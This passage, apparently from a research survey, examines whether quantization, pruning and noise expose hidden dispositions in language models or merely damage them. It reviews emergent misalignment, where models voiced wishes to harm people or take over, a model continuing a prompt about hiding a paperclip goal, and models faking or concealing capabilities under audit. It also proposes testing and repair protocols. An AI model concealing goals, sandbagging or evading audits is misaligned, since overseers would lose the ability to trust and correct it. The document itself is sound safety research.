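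Ji and colleagues' experiments also used further training. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved three checkpoints of each during training. They then trained later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones. In all 27 comparisons, prediction error was lower when the later checkpoint was trained on the earlier one's answers, by 0.0002 to 0.096. But this error also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the result would look the same if earlier checkpoints wrote more uniform answers.

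In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The deterioration then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretraining distribution. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

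The unsafe examples pushed the models towards unsafe answers, so the models would have become less safe even without a pull towards pretraining. The levelling off could also mean that the safety score had little further to fall. The best evidence for the pull is that more safe training left the models worse off, which is harder to explain without it. But this doesn't show that damage has the same effect.

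Rounding gives a more direct reason to expect a return to the base model's behaviour, because it can erase small changes to the weights, as it did with those made by unlearning. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested in *DAQ* whether rounding also erases post-training. They trained DeepSeek-V3 on a small set of dialogues in a distinctive style, rounded it to eight bits and compared it with its base model. Two other studies allow a comparison between base, tuned and perturbed models. Wee and colleagues measured safety knowledge after four-bit rounding, and *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) measured how well a small Llama model followed instructions after losing 40% of its feed-forward neurons.

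| Measure | Base model | Tuned model | Tuned model after perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue style, DeepSeek-V3 (0 to 2) | 0.215 | 1.709 | 1.081 to 1.323 with plain rounding, as low as 0.260 with rounding tuned to minimise error |
| SafetyBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 51.6 to 57.5 with careful methods, 36.6 to 37.5 with crude ones |
| Following instructions, Llama 3.2 1B | 10.4% | 36.4% | 14.6% |

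The style result looks most like a return to the base model's behaviour, since the style almost disappeared while general ability hardly changed. But the model may be a special case. DeepSeek publishes V3's weights in an eight-bit format, and Yu and colleagues converted them to higher precision before training. The base weights were therefore probably still values that the eight-bit format can represent exactly, and rounding after training could return many of them to those values. In most models, rounding would change the base weights too. The test also measured a conversational style, not safety.

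The SafetyBench scores fit a partial return to the base model's behaviour only when the rounding was careful. Crude rounding lowered the score to well below the base model's, so it must have destroyed something the base model had.

The pruned Llama scored almost the same as its base model did after the same pruning (15.2%). *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* infers that pruning removed what instruction training had added. This is plausible, but such heavy damage might bring almost any small model to about 15%, and two models with the same score can give different answers.

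A base model and its assistant may also respond similarly to damage because they share internal mechanisms. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that, in four models, largely the same backup components compensate for an ablated component in the base and instruction-tuned versions. The two can therefore respond similarly even if the assistant has lost nothing it learned in post-training.

No published study seems to have directly compared a perturbed assistant's answers to harmful requests with its own base model's answers. Simple agreement between the two would show little, because *PMoL* (2024) reports that base and aligned models already choose the same token at 81% of positions on average. Researchers should therefore look at the other 19%. An assistant that is returning to its base model should choose the base model's token at many of those positions, whereas one that is merely damaged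 should often choose a token that neither intact model would have chosen. Researchers should also perturb the base model in the same way, to show which changes damage causes in both.

### A switch to another character

Marks and colleagues propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this account the persona selection model. If they are right, misbehaviour could come from a different character rather than from the base model as a whole.

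The best evidence that a model's character can change is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They trained chat models to write code with security flaws that the prompts hadn't asked for. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models, especially GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then gave toxic responses to general prompts. Some produced text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world.

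Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of person would write each answer. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is probably a teacher. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead argues that narrow training erodes safety training. Erosion may well contribute, but on its own it doesn't explain why the stated purpose of the code matters so much.

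Evidence from inside the models also points to a change of character. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after such training. In pretraining text, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites further work in which models trained on different narrow tasks developed the same representation of general misalignment.

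*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the trained model's activations towards honesty, along a direction computed from the original model, cut that rate to between 21% and 24%. So the trained model still had the original's mechanism for honesty but was using it less.

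Emergent misalignment does not simply return a model to its pretrained behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the alignment scores of emergently misaligned models with those of the pretrained model. The average and spread usually differed by more than chance would explain, though the two sets of scores showed some signs of correlation.

Whether damage can switch a model's character is less clear. Random noise, unlike flawed code, carries no information about who is writing, so it would have to disrupt whatever keeps the model in the Assistant's role. One candidate is a pattern of activity that accompanies Assistant-like behaviour in the "persona space" Anthropic describes in several open models. Pushing activations away from that pattern can make a model respond as if it were not an AI assistant. Marks and colleagues report that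 the pattern is already present in the base models.

Pruning can also strengthen a chosen character. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026), a standard pruning method gave the chat version of Llama 2 13B a wealth-seeking score of 59.5%. A version of the method that contrasts opposing personas raised this to 70.5%. For the base model, the scores were 54.5% and 66.0%. But the researchers picked the weights to bring out a persona, which ordinary pruning doesn't do.

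If noise had switched a model to a different character, several traits should change together, such as its tone, values and self-description, and they should stay consistent through a long answer. A fall in refusals alone would be poor evidence of a switch. Marks and colleagues suggest that when attackers add meaningless strings to a prompt, the model is still trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly, much as a character in a story might act strangely if someone got the author drunk. Noise in the weights or activations seems more like this than like a switch to another character.

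### Imitating drunkenness

*In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere, 2026) reports that five models became less safe when they were induced to write like drunk people. They were more likely to give harmful answers and to reveal information shared in confidence. Spelling mistakes alone had much less effect, and playing someone sober but uninhibited generally had less effect too. Removing the toxic messages from the training text did not remove the problem.

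Models that act drunk are imitating what text says drunk people do, but nothing has damaged their computation. Shetty and colleagues say they do not claim to model intoxication. A closer human parallel is someone who has unknowingly drunk a placebo and acts the way they believe drunk people act. Adding noise, by contrast, disturbs the computation without giving the model a role to play, so weaker safety in a model that imitates drunkenness is no evidence about what noise reveals. Researchers should also avoid telling a noised model that someone has drugged or damaged it, since the model might then play that role.

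### Obedience without its check

A model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that rounding this cache to four bits made Qwen 2.5 7B answer 465 harmful requests that it had previously refused. Each answer differed from the original refusal at the first token. Mistral 7B changed its response to only 50 requests. Of those responses, 8% differed at the first token and 74% first differed between the second and the tenth.

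A change at the first token could be enough to turn a refusal into a full answer. Marks and colleagues point out that once a reply has opened by agreeing to help, the most consistent way to continue is to keep helping. The ordinary helpfulness learned in post-training would then explain the answer, without a hostile character or a return to pretraining. But a reply that was gibberish throughout would probably also differ at the first token, so a change there supports this explanation only if the new answers make sense.

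The form of a perturbed model's answers helps to distinguish obedience from a return to base-model behaviour. An obedient assistant would answer the request, whereas a base model might only continue the text, for instance with a page from a web forum. The perturbed model's ability to follow harmless instructions also helps to distinguish them. The pruned Llama had lost most of that ability, so obedience would have been a poor explanation if it had produced something harmful.

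### Noise that looks like meaning

*Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) found that four-bit rounding changed which word a model chose when the two most likely words were almost equally probable, as in the earlier example of "I can't" and "Sure". The model then continues from the new word, so a small, arbitrary rounding error can lead to a fluent passage that means something quite different.

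Such a slip could even produce a confession. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by giving its goal as making paperclips and reasoning about how to hide it. The paperclip goal is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it. If noise led a model to write a similar opening, the model might confess to the same goal for the same reason.

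This weakens the earlier test, which looks for the same specific aim under different perturbations, since a famous story may be the only reason the aim recurs. A benign model with the same damage would probably mention paperclips too. An aim that no story would suggest, such as a preference for one obscure supplier, would be much better evidence of a concealed disposition.

Damage can also make a model look more truthful. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* reports that pruning 60% of the feed-forward neurons in a small Llama base model raised one of its truthfulness scores from 0.377 to 0.466, while its general knowledge score fell from 0.311 to 0.255. This truthfulness score is the share of probability that the model gives to true answers. Suppose a question has two true and two false options. A model that gives the false ones 70% of the probability, because it has learned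 a common myth, scores 0.30. If damage erases everything it has learned and it spreads its probability evenly, it scores 0.50. The score on a stricter version of the test, where the model must pick the single best answer, barely changed (0.234 to 0.238).

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a model that was pruned to weaken its harmful responses and then attacked to get past its refusals. When asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, the pruned model wrote one condemning it. Anyone who treats harmful text from a damaged model as its true opinion should, to be consistent, treat this poem the same way.

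### Is there a real model underneath?

People who discuss what a perturbation reveals often assume that there is a real model behind the Assistant. A popular image shows the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiling mask. In the strongest version of this view, the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues discuss this view without endorsing it. Ji and colleagues hold the milder view that language models inherently resist alignment, which could be true even if the models had no goals.

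The best argument for the shoggoth is that goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character to imitate. Networks that began with random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone. Heavy reinforcement learning might similarly give a language model aims that don't belong to the Assistant. However, such aims would come from post-training, so damage that took the model back towards its base would erase them rather than expose them. There is also little sign of such aims in ordinary use. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook. A text predictor would do the same, and nothing in the continuation suggests a hidden agent.

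An opposing view is that the underlying model can play many characters and has no preference among them. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an operating system running a simulation in which only the simulated people have goals. They credit earlier versions of this idea to several writers, including Andreas, Shanahan and the pseudonymous janus. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) offers some support. When base models were given examples and hints about content, their answers were as similar to aligned models' answers as the aligned models' answers were to each other. The base models could therefore already imitate a helpful assistant as well as villains, and it is hard to see why the villains should count as more real.

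The objection is that post-training seems to give the whole model the Assistant's preferences, which then affect even the text it writes as the user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised a probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same bias appeared across many variants, whereas the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

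This is also the best argument for a third view, that the post-trained assistant is as real as anything beneath it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic come close to this view when they write that the company's constitution for Claude "plays a role in constituting Claude". They are unsure which account is right, and they note that the operating-system view can explain the coin result as the Assistant's traits leaking into everything the model writes. Handfield and Bird's point that Jim isn't lactose intolerant, because his own body makes lactase, also supports the third view.

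A tendency can be real even if it is easy to change. A little narrow training gave Llama 3.3 70B a much worse character, which could be taken as evidence that the assistant isn't the real model. But base models are easy to change too, since developers can turn them into assistants with comparatively little training. People also tend to see what is good in a person as their true self, and those who picture a model as a shoggoth do the reverse without better evidence.

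"The real model" can therefore refer to the base model, the trained weights or the Assistant, and a perturbation may reveal something about one of them but not the others. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. If it learned to switch and noise prevented that, it would start naming the medal winners. The model would have been withholding this information, although neither Alice nor Bob had lied.

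## How should models that will run in degraded form be tested?

A developer should not release a four-bit model that gives poison recipes the original model refuses to give, whatever the cause. But the developer needs to know the cause to decide what to repair and to tell whether users of the original are also at risk.

If rounding revealed a disposition that the original model was hiding, repairing the four-bit copy would leave the main problem in place, because the original may still act on that disposition whenever it has no reason to hide it. If rounding removed a restraint on following instructions, the developer needs to restore refusals in the four-bit version, through more safety training or a separate filter on its answers. The original still refuses, but the developer now knows that a small change can stop it from refusing, which matters if anyone can download the weights. If rounding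 created a new fault, a gentler rounding method may remove it, and the failure is almost no evidence about the original.

### How models come to run in degraded form

Anyone can round an open model's weights and upload the result, so the person who made a popular compressed file is often not the developer who tested the model. Companies that host open models also use lower precision. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 services offering either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. According to the providers, 15 use eight-bit weights, eight use four-bit and only four use 16-bit. The other ten don't state a precision.

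Models can also degrade by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai word might appear in an English answer.

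The remaining fault was an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround for a mismatch in precision had hidden it. Some operations ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024, and its engineers exposed the error when they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround.

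These faults did not alter the model's weights, but such a fault could still affect refusals. If a model begins 99% of its refusals with "I" and the software discards that token, the reply has to begin some other way. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused less often during the faults. Its usual checks include safety evaluations, but its evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

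Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, had a similar problem when other companies ran its models. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that users kept finding odd benchmark scores after the release of K2 Thinking. Wrong sampling settings caused many of them, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers. It now publishes six checks for providers, which together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. One uses long mathematics answers because short tests can hide the effects of quantization. The others cover sampling settings, images, tool use and coding. None of the six tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

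Developers' safety results cover the versions they tested. For models such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI post-trained at about four bits, the tested version is also the one most people run. If someone else rounds a model's weights, the resulting version may have no safety results, and the law may not require any. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original, and rounding uses a tiny fraction of that.

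### Checking which model a server runs

Users of a hosted model see only its answers, but they can test whether those answers come from the published weights. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers from the server and from a trusted copy of the model, then measure how often the answers match, position by position. Let *A* be the average number of matching tokens between two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, *B* the average between two answers from the server, and *C* the average between one of each. In simplified form, the distance between the two sources is

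*A* + *B* − 2*C*

If all three averages are 20, the distance is zero. If answers from different sources match at only 14 positions on average, the distance is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. The test then calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantization with a median success rate of 77%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each. The outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations, only one or two would fail by chance if all 31 were running those weights.

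Newer tests differ over whether quantization should count as a deviation. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes work by Cai and colleagues that treats it as a form of model substitution. Mei and colleagues instead count eight-bit and four-bit weights as legitimate, because they want to catch providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, their test usually detected a provider that did this for 10% of requests. But three services running Qwen at four bits almost never triggered it, so passing the test doesn't show that a service refuses as reliably as the original model.

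The differences can be large when the seller is less open. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that resell access to commercial models without the developers' permission. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to chosen prompts. Scores for harmful output ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high. The study doesn't establish what caused these differences, but researchers who run a safety experiment through such a service may be testing a different model from the one they name.

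### The case for tampering with a model before release

Testing a model with prompts can establish only a lower limit on how dangerous it is, because an untried prompt might elicit harmful behavior even if all the others failed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* argues for also changing the model itself, much as engineers test structures under heavier loads than they expect them to carry.

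Researchers used eight methods to make 64 versions of Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, and added one published model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five ways of finding effective prompts and six kinds of tampering, including pruning and fine-tuning. The original Llama answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The best unlearning method lowered this to 26%, about what guessing would produce. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

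In 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. In 60, it recovered at least as much as a separate prompt attack from the UK's AI Security Institute. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, so a developer can use fairly little compute to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract.

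Unlike fine-tuning, pruning is a perturbation in the sense used so far, and the models that recovered more knowledge after pruning also tended to reveal more under prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions of the worst prompt attack's result, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. However, every model in the study came from Llama 3 8B, and none of the attacks used quantization or random noise. In a smaller test of refusals, fine-tuning again tended to overcome them better than prompts did, but with only nine models, the researchers found no reliable correlation between fine-tuning and prompt results.

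Developers have sometimes released open models without testing how they behave after tampering. Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, according to the same study. *TamperBench* (2026) makes this testing easier by collecting attacks and defences in one toolkit, which measures both harmfulness and general ability after tampering.

### Should auditors add noise routinely?

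Unlike fine-tuning, random noise requires no examples, so an auditor can use it without knowing roughly what to look for. It exposed nearly all the fakers that Clymer and colleagues built, and it helped Mistral Large solve problems it had been getting wrong even though it had not been told to fail. Auditors therefore have good reason to include noise in their tests. But noise barely helped with the password-locked models or with models trained to deny a secret, so auditors should not be reassured when a noise test finds nothing.

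One objection to routine noise tests is the amount of computation they require. Tice and colleagues' method uses 500 noised runs, so a test with 1,000 questions would require half a million answers. An auditor could use fewer noise patterns but might then miss a rare effect. If one pattern in ten breaks a model's concealment, an auditor needs 29 patterns for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. An auditor testing a quantized file doesn't need to sample patterns, because rounding isn't random.

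Noise tests can also raise false alarms, since noise sometimes improves the scores of benign models. An auditor who checks 20 behaviours at five noise levels makes 100 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will look suspicious in a benign model. Choosing the behaviours in advance and repeating any positive result with new noise patterns would remove most of these false alarms.

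Researchers also haven't agreed on how much noise to use. In activations alone, they have used anything from 5% to 100% of the normal spread. Defining noise levels by their effect on the model would make results easier to compare. For example, an auditor could report behaviour at the noise levels that lower a model's score on ordinary questions by two, five and ten points.

### A testing protocol

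A developer deciding whether to release a quantized model should test the exact file that people will run, with the same software, chat formatting, system prompt, sampling settings and cache precision. These details can matter as much as the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, about getting Kimi K2 to use tools properly, advises users to choose versions of the model with updated chat templates. The developer should run the safety test even if the model's text quality is good. Kadadekar's index of changes in refusal wording can at most help decide which files to test first.

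Testers should give the original and quantized versions the same prompts, in every language the product supports. They should sort the answers into refusals, answers that would really help someone do harm, harmless replies and nonsense, and have people check a sample. They should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

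The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest change that matters. Suppose the original model gives harmful help 5% of the time and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise, at the usual 5% significance level. If each version received a separate set of prompts, they would need about 140 per version to detect a rise to 15%, but over 1,000 to detect a rise to 8%. Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces these numbers.

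Testing once before release can't catch a fault that appears later on the servers. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, 100 randomly timed test requests will miss it about 45% of the time. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once requires about 370 requests, and one odd answer may not attract attention. Providers should keep sending a small, fixed set of safety prompts to every type of server and compare the results over time.

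Finding out what a perturbation reveals about the original model takes more work, because the auditor needs benign models with the same loss of ability, several doses of the perturbation, and a count of incoherent answers at each dose. The invented results below are for a model that might have a hidden willingness to sell customer data.

| Points lost on ordinary questions | Suspect model sells data | Benign controls sell data | Incoherent answers, both |
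|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 31% | 4% | 3% |
| 15 | 18% | 15% | 40% |

An auditor who tested only the heaviest dose would see little difference between the models. Testing only the suspect model at the middle dose might lead the auditor to attribute its whole rate to a hidden tendency, when the controls also reach 4% at that dose. The full table shows that the suspect model's rate rises early and the controls' rates don't. This difference is worth investigating, but it doesn't yet show a hidden aim.

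The auditor should then give the undamaged model scenarios in which nobody seems to be watching. If it sells data in those scenarios, the finding no longer depends on the noise. If it never does, the auditor should report an unexplained difference between the damaged and undamaged models and look for the cause inside the model, rather than claim that it has a hidden goal.

### Repairing a quantized model

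Chen and colleagues, who tested quantized versions of Llama 2, also developed a repair called Q-resafe. They give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, label the original's answers as better, and train the quantized model to prefer them. They update only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. Updating 60% of the weights cut the share of harmful answers from a four-bit Llama 2 from 42.2% to 1.8%, close to the original's 0.3%. Updating only 20% was faster, but 13.9% of answers were still harmful. Ordinary preference training restored safety about as well as Q-resafe but took three to eight times as long.

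For AWQ, they instead kept the important weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to four. Averaged over six sampling settings, 24.6% of the original model's answers were harmful, compared with 36.4% after ordinary AWQ and 25.0% after the repair. But the repair may use up much of the memory that quantization saves. If they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, their default share, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight, and a model with seven billion weights would take up 9.8 gigabytes instead of 3.5 at four bits.

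Wee and colleagues try to prevent the damage while quantizing, using their penalty on resemblance to the base model. Their method adjusts the model before rounding so as to minimise

*D*(chat, quantized) − 0.75 · *D*(base, quantized)

Here *D* measures how far apart two models' word probabilities are. The first term keeps the quantized model close to the original chat model. The second term, the penalty, counts only the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. Without that limit, setting the 0.75 to 1 ruined the model's text.

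In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered about half the safety score that the best rival method lost. The gain was smaller in Llama 2 7B (49.7 against 48.9) and Qwen2 7B (66.8 against 66.5). The method needs no safety examples, but it needs the base model, which some developers don't publish.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use eight-bit quantization to restore refusals that chat models have lost through fine-tuning. For each layer, they find a boundary that separates the original chat model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then tune the quantization settings to move activations on harmful prompts further onto the harmful side, while leaving those on harmless prompts where they were.

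| | Q-resafe | Contrastive loss | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B, four bits | Llama 3.1 8B, four bits | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, eight bits |
| Safety measure | Harmful answers | SafetyBench score | Harmful answers |
| Without the repair | 42.2% | 57.5 | 37.3% |
| With the repair | 1.8% | 60.1 | 7.6% |
| Ability, without and with | 6.4 and 7.1 out of 10 | 65.3% and 65.5% | 47.9% and 47.2% |
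| Cost | 1.2 GPU-hours | 26 minutes instead of 22, for Llama 2 7B | About 40 minutes on one consumer GPU |

The columns measure different things, so the table can't show which repair is best. It does show that a repair can restore safety with little loss of ability and little computing time in models of up to 13 billion weights. None of the three studies tested a larger model.

All three repairs depend on the original chat model being a good guide to safe behaviour. That is reasonable if quantization or fine-tuning removed a restraint, but dangerous if quantization revealed a disposition that the original concealed. Q-resafe would then treat the original's answers as the better ones and train the quantized model to conceal the disposition too. The developer would lose the warning sign, but the disposition would remain. A developer should therefore keep the unrepaired version and examine the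 original before relying on a repaired copy.
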